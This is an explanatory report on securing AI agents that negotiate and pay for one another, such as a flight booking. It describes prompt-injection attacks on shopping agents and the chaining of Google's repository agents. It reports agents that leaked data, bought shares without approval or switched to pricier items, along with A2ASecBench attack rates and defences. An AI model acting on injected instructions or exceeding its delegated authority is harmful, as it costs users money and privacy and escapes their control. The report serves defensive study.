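session = responder's policy ∩ agent A's permissions ∩ agent B's permissions

A badly written policy can block legitimate requests but cannot add permissions that the registry did not sign. An agent can create child agents with fewer permissions, but these must stay within its own organisation, so the traveller's assistant would have to deal with the airline's booking agent through a session. A session allows only the permissions that both agents have, which does not suit a buyer and a seller very well. If the assistant may pay but not issue tickets, and the booking agent may issue tickets but not spend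 the traveller's money, they have no permissions in common. The design would work only if both agents had a joint permission such as "take part in a flight purchase".

The two agents also derive a shared secret by hashing four values they have just sent each other. Anyone who can read those messages can compute the same secret. An encrypted connection would prevent this, but InterSAGE's threat model includes an attacker who intercepts traffic on every network path. This step needs correcting before anyone builds it. InterSAGE is a positioning paper that leaves detailed proofs and performance tests for later.

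In *Self-Certifying Identity and Capability-Based Delegation for Autonomous AI Agents* (Duda, Korczynski and colleagues, 2026), the companies behind the two agents negotiate first. Both companies sign a capability that identifies them and their agents and sets the permitted actions, spending limit and time window. Like a key-bound token, the capability works only for an agent that holds the right private key. The agents use a Diffie-Hellman exchange to agree on a shared secret that an eavesdropper cannot work out. The capability shows that the assistant's maker approved the purchase, but it does not name the traveller, whose consent would need separate evidence.

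| Design | How authority narrows | Where the traveller appears | What strangers need | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | An authorisation server issues a more limited token | Beside the agent in the token | Trust between their organisations | Internet-Draft, expired 16 September 2026 |
| Duda and colleagues | Two companies agree limits for each mission | Not a named party | A trusted store of public keys, such as DNS | Internet-Draft, expires 28 December 2026 |
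| InterSAGE | Each stage takes a subset of the last | Not a separate identity | A shared global registry | Research proposal |
| AGNTCY | Rules for each tool now, task tokens later | In the sample task token | Trust in whoever issued the agent's credential | Tool rules available, task tokens not |

Neither draft is a standard. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it lapses after six months unless its authors update or replace it. King and colleagues mostly combine existing OAuth tools, so companies could adopt their approach sooner, but it assumes the two organisations already have some basis for trust. Duda and colleagues' approach lets companies with no prior relationship start negotiating.

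### Signed payment mandates

Google's AP2, the payment layer for A2A, applies the same idea to purchases through mandates, which are signed records of what the user authorised. The two kinds in version 0.2, released in April 2026, are a Checkout Mandate for the merchant and a Payment Mandate for the companies that handle the payment.

If the traveller is present, the airline first signs the final order. Both mandates contain a hash of that order, so nobody can use them for a different one. The traveller sees and approves the details on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls. The service that holds the traveller's payment details checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase. The airline checks the Checkout Mandate before it takes the money.

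If the traveller will be away, they approve open mandates in advance. These contain the assistant's public key and limits, such as a maximum of $400 and a list of permitted sellers. When the assistant finds a flight, it signs closed mandates for that order, and the airline and payment companies check them against the open ones. This resembles the first two grants in the booking example.

According to AP2's security document, an attacker may manipulate the agent, and the limits are meant to contain the damage. But Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, found that Google's sample agent for purchases with the user present sets no limits, and that AP2's software reports no violation when the list of limits is empty. A developer who starts from this sample depends on the user to notice a bad purchase. Google's sample agent for purchases with the user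 absent does set a price range and a list of payees.

#### What tests of AP2 found

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) reports the first published attacks on an AP2 shopping agent. Every mandate remained valid during the attacks. Text added to a product's description moved the product to the top of the agent's ranking in all 10 trials, compared with none of 10 without the text. In another 10 trials, a malicious user obtained another customer's data twice. These rates are rough because the tests used few trials, one model and a single shopping task.

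Louck and colleagues ran larger tests, mainly on the models that AP2's samples use by default, with a dishonest merchant as the attacker. The agent fetched another user's payment details in 90% of attempts, and in 56% it built a cart that did not match the displayed offer. In the third attack, the merchant added only a factual claim about stock or a product's history, and the agent switched to a more expensive item 73.3% of the time. All 17 Google models tested were vulnerable to this attack, but it succeeded only 1.2% of the time against one model from another company.

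Louck and colleagues propose a defence that treats the user's signed intent as a capability. It ties each lookup of payment details to the session that requested it, and compares each item in the cart with the offer the agent saw. These checks blocked the first two attacks with no false alarms. They can't block the third, because the more expensive item was on offer at that price. For that attack, the defence requires the user to confirm any spending that the intent did not cover. If the traveller has stated a budget, purchases within it need no confirmation, but a seller can still push the assistant from a $345 ticket to a $395 one.

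Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight as high risk. In one demonstration, a user wanted a camera for at most $50. The merchant claimed checkout might require up to $80, and the agent drew up an open mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on the payee. A second agent, whose job was to flag such differences, had received looser instructions in a software update and did not flag this one. The user approved, and the merchant charged $80. All the signatures were valid, and the charge was within the limit the user had signed.

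Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they built their own and tested it in a laboratory. The results show that a signed mandate can record a bad decision, but not how often shoppers lose money this way.

### Formal proofs and their assumptions

A formal proof can rule out every attack of a given kind, but only in a mathematical model of the protocol. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) modelled AP2 and three other payment protocols in Tamarin, a program that either proves a property or finds a sequence of events that breaks it. The modelled attacker controls the network and can read, change and resend messages, but can't break the cryptography or steal keys from honest parties. The researchers don't assume that the agent follows its user's wishes, and they trust a wallet only for the payment terms it explicitly confirms.

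Jiang and colleagues found 40 new problems, 10 of them in AP2. If two merchants have no identification number, AP2's software checks only their names and websites against the list of permitted payees, so a different merchant displaying the same name and website would pass. In another protocol, a client that retried after losing a reply could have one request deducted from its budget twice. For each problem, they added the missing check to the model and proved that the violated property then held. They do not claim that all 40 affect live systems, and people must check that each model matches its specification because Tamarin cannot.

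Several delegation schemes also come with proofs:

- *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proves that an agent gets access only if some human has the permission, a valid chain of delegation leads from that human to the agent, and the agent's scope covers the action. The proof assumes well-formed access rules. It does not by itself rule out a confused deputy, because the human with the permission might not be the one making the request.
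- *SUDP* (2026) keeps a secret, such as a password, with a custodian that uses it on the agent's behalf. The attacker controls the agent and most of the network. The proof assumes that the user, the user's login device and the custodian are honest, and that the user's approvals reach the custodian over a protected connection. In the model the user approves every request, so the proof does not cover whether the user should have.
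- *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) reports that AITH, a delegation protocol by Chen, has five theorems checked in Tamarin against the same kind of network attacker.

InterSAGE argues in prose that its properties hold, assuming an honest registry, sound cryptography and a protected component that never signs without authorisation. None of these results would have protected the camera buyer, because the buyer had approved the $80 limit.

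### Consent fatigue

Narrow permissions require the traveller to make more decisions. If the traveller allows exactly $345 and the fare rises to $350, the assistant has to ask again. A $400 limit would let the purchase go through, but it would also let a dishonest seller charge $55 more than the original fare without the assistant checking with the traveller. If the assistant asked about every step, including each search and each company it contacts, the traveller would soon approve requests without reading them.

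South expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents spread, and warns that approving them by reflex is itself a security risk. Broad approval in advance doesn't solve the problem, because it gives a flexible agent more authority than most of its tasks need.

The results for AITH suggest how much fixed rules could reduce the number of actions users have to approve. The protocol let 79.5% of actions proceed, blocked 14.4% and referred 6.1% to a person. At those rates, a user whose assistant took 200 actions a day would get about 12 approval requests instead of 200. Twelve a day may still be too many, and the rates would differ for other tasks and rules. They also don't measure how many of the blocked actions were legitimate, or how well people judged the referred ones.

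A reasonable compromise is to ask the traveller once for a purpose, a budget, a deadline and any limits on sellers, and let software enforce them. The assistant would ask again only to exceed a limit or do something hard to undo. King and colleagues describe a similar approach called step-up authentication, in which an ordinary token is enough to read data but changing or deleting it requires stronger proof.

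The wording of the remaining requests also matters. The camera buyer saw an expected price of $50 and an $80 limit described as room for checkout costs. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the approval screen show the exact maximum, make clear when the mandate would allow payment to anyone, and reject any maximum above the user's original limit. This last check still works when the user has stopped reading, because it doesn't depend on their judgement.

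## Handle hostile messages from correctly identified agents

The traveller's assistant can now identify the seller, and the seller can check how much the assistant may spend. The seller's next message may still be unsafe to act on, even if its signature is valid. The seller may be dishonest, or it may be honest but pass on an instruction that its model picked up from a web page, a customer review or another agent.

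PECB, a certification body, describes a malicious remote agent that talked to a financial assistant over several turns and adapted its messages to the assistant's replies. In one scenario, the assistant revealed its configuration, its tools and earlier conversations with users. In another, the assistant bought shares without the user's approval. Users would not have noticed this in the chat, because chatbots normally hide the messages that agents exchange.

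A hostile message need not contain a command. *ConVerse*, by Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, tests personal assistants that deal with outside travel, property and insurance services. Of its 864 attacks, 611 target private data and 253 target security. If a seller asks for a passport number before quoting a fare, a filter that looks for suspicious instructions could easily miss the request because it is only a question.

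### How an outside instruction becomes a trusted task

Suppose the assistant asks a travel-guide agent which New York airport to use, and an attacker has planted an instruction on a page about airports:

1. The guide agent reads the page, and its model includes the instruction in its advice.
2. The assistant's model treats the advice as part of the job. It turns the instruction into a task for the airline's booking agent, such as cancelling an existing reservation.
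3. The booking agent checks the assistant's signature and permissions. Both checks succeed, because the assistant really did send the task and is allowed to cancel reservations.
4. The booking agent cancels the reservation.

The models reword the text along the way, so the booking agent receives an ordinary request with no trace of the web page. The agent might have refused the same request if it had come from the attacker. If the traveller had given a narrower grant that left out cancellations, the attack would stop at the third step, but such a grant would not stop a hostile instruction to do something it allows.

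### The flaw in Google's ADK repository

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is software for building agents. Google keeps the Python version in a public GitHub repository, where it used agents for routine chores. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that the company Pillar Security found that a stranger could use one of these agents to start another.

The first agent was open to the public and would read, label and comment on each new pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. The second had more authority, and only comments from trusted accounts could start it. But the first agent posted from an account with collaborator status, which counted as trusted. A stranger could therefore give orders to the second agent by writing a pull request that led the first to post them in a comment. The access check correctly identified the account that posted the comment but did not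 cover who had influenced its content.

Pillar calls this the first real-world case of one agent exploiting another in production. The flaw was in a production system, but Lisichkin demonstrated the attack in a replica. Other researchers had already injected text into the live public agent, so the attack's first step was realistic.

The second agent's run exposed an access token. An attacker could use it to edit other people's comments and submit reviews from GitHub's automation account. That would be enough to fake a record of a maintainer requesting a review and an agent approving the code, though a person would still have to merge the change.

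Pillar reported the flaw on 2 June 2026. Google declined to pay a reward because the attack still depended on deceiving a maintainer, but it credited Pillar and hardened the repository.

Within days of the discovery, Google had added two more agents with a similar weakness. One analysed public issues and could trigger the other, which wrote code. The second agent ran alongside the collaborator account's long-lived credential and a key to a Google Cloud project. Pillar reported this on 5 June, the affected workflows were gone by 2 July, and Google confirmed the fix on 21 July. Google considered the impact limited because code goes through an internal import and review before it reaches the codebase.

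*My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) gives no severity score for either flaw. The maximum score of 10 it reports is for an earlier flaw in the workflows around Google's Gemini command-line tool.

Lisichkin credits Google's existing safeguards, such as human review, with preventing a compromise of the repository. Pillar mainly advises giving each agent its own identity with narrow permissions instead of a person's account, and letting one agent start a more powerful one only after a check that injected text cannot fake.

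### Mohiuddin's findings in MCP servers

According to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026), independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported in October 2026 that five organisations had fixed the same type of flaw in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

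The flaw is server-side request forgery, in which a server contacts a web address supplied by an agent without checking where it leads. Anyone who can influence the agent can then make the server contact internal systems that outsiders can't reach.

The flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and has a severity score of 8.0 out of 10. The fix checks destinations against lists of allowed and blocked network addresses. At JPMorgan, one tool on a documentation server checked addresses against an approved list, but another tool on that server did not. Mohiuddin rates that flaw as medium and says JPMorgan has deployed a fix. Weaviate now restricts the affected settings to Google's own hosts. Five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims, still had unresolved findings in early October.

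Mohiuddin also found that a data export server from the security company Rapid7 had a different flaw, which let an attacker insert data into a database query. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, gives the Rapid7 flaw's severity as 2.7 and says version 1.5.0 fixed Google's flaw.

#### New class of attack or prompt injection?

In *Protocol Pivoting*, a preprint from May 2026, Mohiuddin defines the broader pattern of "protocol pivoting" as an attack that enters through one protocol, exploits the trust between protocols and gains abilities available only through another. For example, an instruction might arrive in the output of an MCP tool and continue to another agent as an A2A task. Mohiuddin argues that existing defences miss such attacks because the designers of each protocol assumed their protocol would operate alone.

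Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec considers the passing of malicious commands between AI agents through MCP essentially a form of prompt injection, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*.

The October fixes support Mohiuddin's prediction in May that teams with no code in common would make the same mistake. But the mistake is an old one in web software, and an attacker can exploit it without a second agent or a second protocol, so the fixes do not establish a new class of flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry on the Google flaw, classifies it as ordinary request forgery and notes that either an attacker or a malicious prompt could trigger it. The severity rating in OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, indicates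 no known attacks when the entry appeared on 31 July.

Vervier's explanation of how the attack works is therefore stronger. The name "protocol pivoting" may still help defenders, because a company that inspects only its MCP traffic will not see what happens after the instruction moves to A2A.

### What A2ASecBench tested

In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) built a set of tests for A2A systems and adapted Google's official A2A samples to travel, healthcare and finance. In each version, a host agent took user requests and passed work to three remote agents, all running Gemini 2.5 Flash. The ranges below cover the three versions. The last column shows results after the researchers added NeMo Guardrails, a filter from Nvidia.

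| Attack | What the attacker does | Success | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Card spoofing | Publishes near-copies of a genuine card | 82–83% | Not tested |
| Capability cloaking | Hides some of an agent's functions from its card | 100% | Not tested |
| Half-open task flooding | Opens many tasks that wait for an answer and never answers | 100% | 85–91% |
| Cycle overflow | Makes agents pass work around in a circle | 100% | 66–73% |
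| Agent-side request forgery | Has a remote agent fetch a file from its own internal systems | 100% | 23–48% |
| Artifact-triggered script injection | Returns a result that contains code for the user's browser | 100% | 91–94% |

In the last two attacks, an honest host forwards the hostile content. The user attacks the remote agent in request forgery, while the remote agent attacks the user in script injection. In both cases the host is a confused deputy, much like the public agent in Google's repository.

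The 100% figures are less informative than they look. Capability cloaking counted as successful if the system failed to notice the hidden functions, and the samples had little ability to detect them. The drop in the system's score on ordinary tasks is a better measure of harm. The score fell from 85.3% to 68.2% in travel, 87.2% to 59.5% in healthcare and 96.2% to 74.9% in finance. Script injection counted as successful once the marked code reached the client agent, whether or not a browser ran it.

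Each spoofing test showed the model one genuine card and ten false ones, so random choice would fail 91% of the time. The tested models, which also included versions of GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok, failed about 82% of the time. They could barely tell the cards apart, but they did not prefer the false ones to the real one.

When Li and colleagues tried the same six attacks on the Agent Network Protocol, each succeeded at least 98% of the time. The three that applied to LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, succeeded every time. The weaknesses are therefore not specific to A2A. However, the A2A samples are demonstrations from 2025, before version 1.0, and production systems may have protections that the samples lack.

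### How far instructions spread

A2ASecBench measures whether hostile content gets through a host, but not how often one model persuades the next. Tests by Qiao and colleagues come closer to measuring this, but they are small and use weak models.

In one test, three agents running Llama 3 8B shared a group chat, and one of them held a secret. Injected prompts got that agent to reveal the secret only once, and the other two did not repeat it. In other group tests of three to five runs each, injected prompts made agents break a simple rule, such as a ban on a certain word, in 0% to 40% of runs.

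Qiao and colleagues also built an A2A hierarchy in which a main agent passed requests to specialists. A request to reveal a secret key failed in all five runs when they sent it once, but succeeded in three of five when they repeated it up to 15 times. Requests for sensitive files succeeded in zero to five runs out of five, depending on the file and the wording.

Repetition matters more as chains get longer. Suppose an instruction has to get through three models, and each passes it on half the time. It arrives with probability 0.5³, or about 13%. If an attacker can try 15 times and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one arrives is:

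1 − (1 − 0.125)¹⁵ ≈ 87%

A long chain therefore offers little protection unless someone notices the failed attempts.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes WASP, a 2025 test of single web agents in which attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases. Many agents began to follow the attacker but couldn't finish, which WASP's creators called "security by incompetence". This is another weak form of protection, because more capable models are more likely to finish.

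Researchers have studied attacks more than defences. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in multi-agent systems, found 44 works that mainly evaluate security. Of these, 42 tested an attack or failure, and only 16 of those also tested a defence.

### Four defences compared

| Defence | In the flight booking | Cost in usefulness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter messages | Block a seller's reply that looks like an injection | Blocks some honest replies | Attackers reword their messages |
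| Mark where text came from | Stop a seller's text from causing a cancellation | More requests for the traveller's approval | Labels can get lost between companies |
| Separate reading from acting | Pass on only the fare, time and flight number | Loses details that don't fit the form | The values can be false |
| Enforce permissions in code | Refuse any charge above $400 | Refuses unusual but legitimate requests | Doesn't stop bad choices within the limits |

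Li et al. and Qiao et al. tested only filters and protective instructions. The drawbacks listed for marking and separation follow from how these designs work, not from trials.

Attacks also reduce the share of tasks an agent completes, so a defence may be worth using even if it lowers that share somewhat when there is no attack. In AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, GPT-4o completed 69% of tasks normally but 50% under attack. A defence that lowered the normal rate by a few percentage points could still help such an agent complete more tasks overall on a network with many attackers, but not on one with few.

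#### Filtering messages

A filter inspects messages before the model reads them, or the model's replies before anyone else reads them. It is the easiest defence to add because it requires no changes to the agent.

NeMo Guardrails worked best on request forgery, where the internal address in the message is easy to spot. It did little against script injection and flooding, where each message may look normal. Li and colleagues placed the filter between the user and the host, so these results do not show how well it would work between agents. They report only how often attacks succeeded with the filter in place, not how many legitimate requests it blocked.

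Qiao and colleagues found that simple filters are easy to get around. A filter that removed a secret code from replies failed in all five runs once the attacker asked for a different format. In a separate test, a trained classifier labelled one hostile request as safe, and the agent then read a protected file in four of five runs.

Attackers can also adapt to stronger defences. Ferrag and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which adaptive prompt injections got past existing defences at least half the time.

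A developer can also add protective instructions to the model. Qiao and colleagues hid instructions in a web page that told an agent to behave differently or to take on another role, and ran each combination 50 times:

| Protection in the agent's instructions | Behaviour attack succeeded | Role attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 98% |
| A list of things not to do | 100% | 94% |
| The same list and a specific way to respond | 4% | 0% |
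| A warning to expect attacks | 64% | 64% |
| A strict definition of the agent's role | 0% | 36% |

Telling the agent what to do helped far more than telling it what to avoid. Li and colleagues recommend protective instructions for host agents, but these results don't justify relying on instructions alone to protect a traveller's money. Even with no successful attacks in 50 trials, the true success rate could be as high as about 6%, and the attacker did not change the text in response to the protection.

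#### Marking where text came from

An agent can label each piece of text with its source and keep the label attached wherever the text is passed. If only the model processes the labels, they work like any other instruction, which the model may not follow. Labels are more reliable if ordinary code checks them and blocks certain actions.

Text that a model writes must inherit the lowest trust level of anything the model read:

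trust(output) = min(trust(input 1), …, trust(input n))

If the traveller's own words have level 2, a contracted partner's level 1 and a stranger's level 0, a plan based on the traveller's request and an unknown seller's reply has level 0. The assistant could use that plan to compare fares but would need the traveller's confirmation to cancel a flight. In Google's repository, this rule would have given the public agent's comment the same level as the stranger's pull request, so the comment could not have started the more powerful agent.

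However, almost everything a web agent writes soon falls to level 0, so the traveller has to approve more actions. Labels are also hard to preserve between companies. A2A already loses the original requester's identity along a chain of agents, and a dishonest go-between could attach a false label.

The software around the model also has to check where tool calls come from. Normally, the model chooses a tool and the software runs it. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) describes flaws in three companies' agent software, which could accept forged tool calls because it didn't check that the model had produced them. In several cases the model never ran, so protective instructions to the model had no effect.

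The Amazon flaw had a severity score of 8.6, and an attacker needed only a valid login to exploit it. The Google and Vercel flaws required more access, such as control over stored session data or code already running in a sandbox. All three companies released fixes, but a similar attack path remained in Strands, Amazon's open-source agent software, in early August. That path is dangerous only if an application lets untrusted callers supply or alter structured messages.

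#### Separating reading from acting

In this design, a model with no tools reads the untrusted text, and a separate component that never sees that text has the tools. For the flight booking, the model would fill in a form with the fare, departure time and flight number. Code would check that the fare is a number and that the flight number has the right format, then pass the form to the component that pays.

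An instruction in the seller's reply can still make the reader enter the wrong fare. But it can't make the reader send the traveller's passport number, because the reader has neither the number nor a way to send it.

The form also discards useful information. If the seller writes that the fare includes no luggage, and the form has no field for luggage, the traveller may not find out until the airport. Adding a free-text field for comments would solve this but would also let hostile text reach the component that makes the payment. A safer option is to show the comments to the traveller and keep them away from that component. This relies on a person reviewing the purchase, so it doesn't suit one that the assistant has to complete overnight.

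#### Enforcing permissions in code

A limit enforced in ordinary code, such as the payment service's $400 check, holds even if the model has fully accepted a hostile message. The checks Louck and colleagues proposed for AP2 are also enforced in ordinary code. They raised no false alarms, but they could not stop a merchant from steering the agent to a more expensive item.

Rules have to be applied everywhere, and much of the work of writing and applying them falls to individual developers. JPMorgan's server had the right check in one tool but not in another. The server in Google's toolbox checked some of its input but then followed redirects to other addresses, so a check has to cover the final destination as well as the first. *The New MCP Specification*, an Akamai analysis by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, notes that MCP's July 2026 release removed unsolicited prompts from servers but left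 developers to build the critical security boundaries.

Rules that are sound on their own can also be unsafe in combination. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Elad Meged of the security company Novee describes tests of coding agents in three vendors' default setups. One step approved a command because it looked safe, and a later step published the output by default. Together they exposed secrets from Anthropic's pipeline. Anthropic fixed each flaw Meged reported, but he kept finding new routes to the same result.

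Checking each action separately cannot catch this, so the code also has to track what the agent has already read. For example, once the assistant has loaded the traveller's passport number, the code could block messages to anyone except the chosen airline. The assistant would then need a new session without the passport number to ask a stranger's agent about hotels.

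## Limit fake identities, false reputation and flooding

The checks so far examine one agent at a time. In a Sybil attack, one swindler registers many agents, each with a valid key and correct signatures, and has them praise a worthless ticket seller or crowd out the airline's real customers.

### Why one party can appear as many

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named the attack and explained why it is hard to prevent. A computer on a network can observe other parties only through their messages. To check whether two identities belong to different parties, it can ask a trusted authority, test the identities itself, or have identities it already accepts vouch for them.

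Without an authority to vouch for identities, the only direct test of whether they belong to different parties is a task that one party could not do for all of them alone. For example, a computer checking identities could send each one a puzzle at the same moment, with a deadline for finding an input whose hash ends in a certain number of zero bits. Each extra zero bit doubles the expected work, but checking an answer takes a single hash. An attacker with one ordinary machine could then answer for only one identity in time.

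Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

- **Unequal resources.** An attacker with ρ times the computing power of the weakest machine the network accepts can pass as ρ parties, rounded down. If the network accepts phones, an attacker who rents 10,000 times a phone's power gets 10,000 identities.
- **Tests at different times.** An attacker can solve one puzzle, then use the same machine for the next identity, so there is no limit on the number of identities.
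- **Vouching.** If a newcomer needs q identities to vouch for it, an attacker who has obtained q identities can vouch for as many more as they like.
- **Uncoordinated testers.** If honest parties run their tests at different times, even a weak attacker can show a different name to each group of q testers. With 1,000 honest parties and q = 10, that makes 100 identities.

The tests therefore work only if everyone has nearly equal resources and the whole network tests all identities at the same time. Douceur considers this unrealistic for a large network, so the remaining option is a trusted authority. The authority can be implicit, as when a network identifies computers by their internet addresses and so relies on whoever allocates them. An agent directory based on domain names similarly relies on domain sellers, and the price of a domain limits how many identities an attacker can afford.

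An explicit authority has to make sure that nobody gets more than one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for this. In practice, someone has to check applicants by hand or in person, which is expensive and slow. The authority must also find and revoke stolen identities.

### Copying agents is almost free

Creating a thousand convincing fake customers used to require people to write reviews and answer questions. A language model can now do both, and its operator can start another copy with a few lines of code.

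*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that many agents edit together, uses a common defence: new identities have very little influence until they have earned a reputation. An attacker can weaken this defence by creating many identities. If each new identity has influence w, m fake ones add at most about m × w. Suppose a newcomer has 1% of the influence of an established agent. Ten fakes then have a tenth of one established agent's influence, but 10,000 have as much as 100 established agents. A waiting period does little to stop a patient attacker, so the proposal also calls for registration costs for operators, limits on how fast anyone can create identities, and software that looks for suspicious patterns of behaviour.

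Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not limit fake identities. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but its exposed database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents for each. Anyone could have registered millions more with a simple loop. People could also post as agents, and Fortune (2026) quotes Wiz's Gal Nagli as saying that nobody could verify which posts came from agents. One person may have good reasons to run many agents, so a high ratio is not itself an attack. But the number of agents on such a site is very weak evidence of how many people agree with something.

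### What 155,000 ratings on ERC-8004 are worth

The traveller's assistant might try to choose a seller by its reputation. ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for registering agents, includes a public registry of ratings for this purpose. It launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and a few days later on BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, two blockchains with lower fees.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected every registration and rating on the three chains up to 13 May, fetched the files that describe the agents, and calculated what each transaction cost.

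| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a service endpoint | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
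| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Few of the registered agents look usable. A service endpoint is an address where an agent offers its services. The study's abstract calls these endpoints "live", but its figures count every endpoint an agent declares, so the share that works may be even lower. Registrations can also be empty for innocent reasons, because some owners reserve a name early and some companies register agents in bulk for their users. One account linked to the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses. The registry has kept growing and held more than 550,000 identities by October.

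#### The price of a false rating

The registry forbids an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can open a new wallet and rate the agent from there. The registry also doesn't require proof that a reviewer used the agent. On each chain, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither a payment record nor a link to a task.

The registry's own summary function takes the mean of the ratings and accepts almost any number as a rating. If an agent has n ratings with mean m, one new rating can move the mean to any target τ:

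new rating = (n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring its score down to zero.

Capping ratings at 100 prevents this, but an attacker can still raise an agent's average with false perfect ratings. If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, raising the mean to τ takes n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) perfect ratings, rounded up. For example, an agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four more to reach 90. On every chain, the median agent needed only one, which cost between a quarter of a cent and six cents. Among agents on Base with payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of the rating.

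They recommend replacing the mean rating with the median, capping each reviewer's influence and requiring a verifiable payment. A median would keep a single extreme rating from distorting the score, but an attacker who supplies more than half of the ratings could still control it. The payment must also be checked. The registry already lets reviewers attach a payment record but doesn't verify it, and on Base the flagged share was 92.6% both with and without one.

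A single score can also mislead when every rating is honest, because a seller's good reviews for weather reports don't show that it can be trusted to sell airline tickets. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate reputation for each subject, to stop agents from earning trust on easy tasks and using it to cheat on valuable ones.

#### How the study flags reviewers, and where it may be wrong

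A new wallet needs some of the chain's currency to pay transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on. They grouped and flagged reviewers whose wallets traced back to the same source, on one chain or across several.

This method can flag innocent people. Many users get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which may pay thousands of customers from one wallet. The stated rule excludes smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) as funders, but not exchanges, so two strangers who use the same exchange could be grouped together. Such false matches become more likely the further back the method traces the money.

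The rule also misses some Sybils. An attacker can avoid detection by funding each wallet from a different source. Because the rule excludes smart contracts, it also misses wallets funded through one. In one case on Base, a single operator funded 80 wallets through a contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a perfect score, and 79 of the wallets did nothing afterwards.

The reviewers' behaviour is separate evidence, strongest on BSC. One group of 20 wallets submitted 21,863 ratings there, about three-quarters of the chain's total, and 73% of those ratings had the same score of 70. Even if 20 different people owned those wallets, a buyer would learn very little from the ratings. The evidence is weaker on Ethereum, where the flagged reviewers wrote less than half of the ratings.

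Coordination is also easier to show than fraud. On Ethereum, flagged ratings look like promotion. They reached 81% of the rated agents that had a valid file and a service, and they raised these agents' median score by 15.9 points where other ratings remained for comparison. On BSC, however, flagged ratings lowered scores by a median of 9.1 points. On Base, they covered 98.5% of rated agents that had no description file, and there is little to gain from promoting an agent that no one can contact. Some of these reviewers may be automated monitors, tests, or people generating activity in the hope of a reward. The assistant should ignore their ratings in any case, since they do not come from independent customers.

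### Trust that starts from the buyer

A rating system can score a seller by how much trust reaches it from parties the buyer already trusts, instead of by counting identities. Each link between two agents has a limit, which can be a sum of money. The seller's score is the maximum flow, which is the most trust that can pass from the buyer to the seller without exceeding any link's limit.

Suppose the traveller's assistant has used a hotel agent and a rail agent before. A swindler runs a thousand fake agents that all recommend the swindler's ticket seller. Two of the fakes have done a little business with the hotel and rail agents and earned some trust.

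| Link | Limit |
|---|---|
| Assistant to hotel agent | $30 |
| Assistant to rail agent | $20 |
| Hotel agent to one fake | $10 |
| Rail agent to another fake | $5 |
| Every link among the fakes and the false seller | $1,000,000 |

At most $10 can flow through the hotel agent and $5 through the rail agent:

maximum flow = min(30, 10) + min(20, 5) = $15

Every route to the false seller crosses one of the two links from an honest agent to a fake. Such a set of links is called a cut, and the flow cannot exceed its total limit, which here is $15. The score would stay at $15 even if the swindler added ten thousand more fakes or raised the limits among them to a billion dollars. A system that counted recommendations would have given the seller a score of a thousand.

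If the hotel agent trusts a genuine airline with $25 and the rail agent trusts it with $20, the airline scores $45 and ranks above the fake seller. But if the hotel agent carelessly raised its limit for the fake seller to $30, that seller's score would rise to $35. The method depends on honest agents being careful about whom they trust.

The $15 limit also applies to each false seller separately, so if the swindler set up ten sellers behind the same two links, each could take $15. To limit the total loss, the system must deduct each payment from the limits of the links that payment uses.

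### Anduin ranks sellers by past payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of graph from payments agents have already made, so nobody has to write a review. It uses 66 million payments over x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web request with digital dollars. The payments ran from 23 March to 26 August 2026 on 16 blockchains and totalled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

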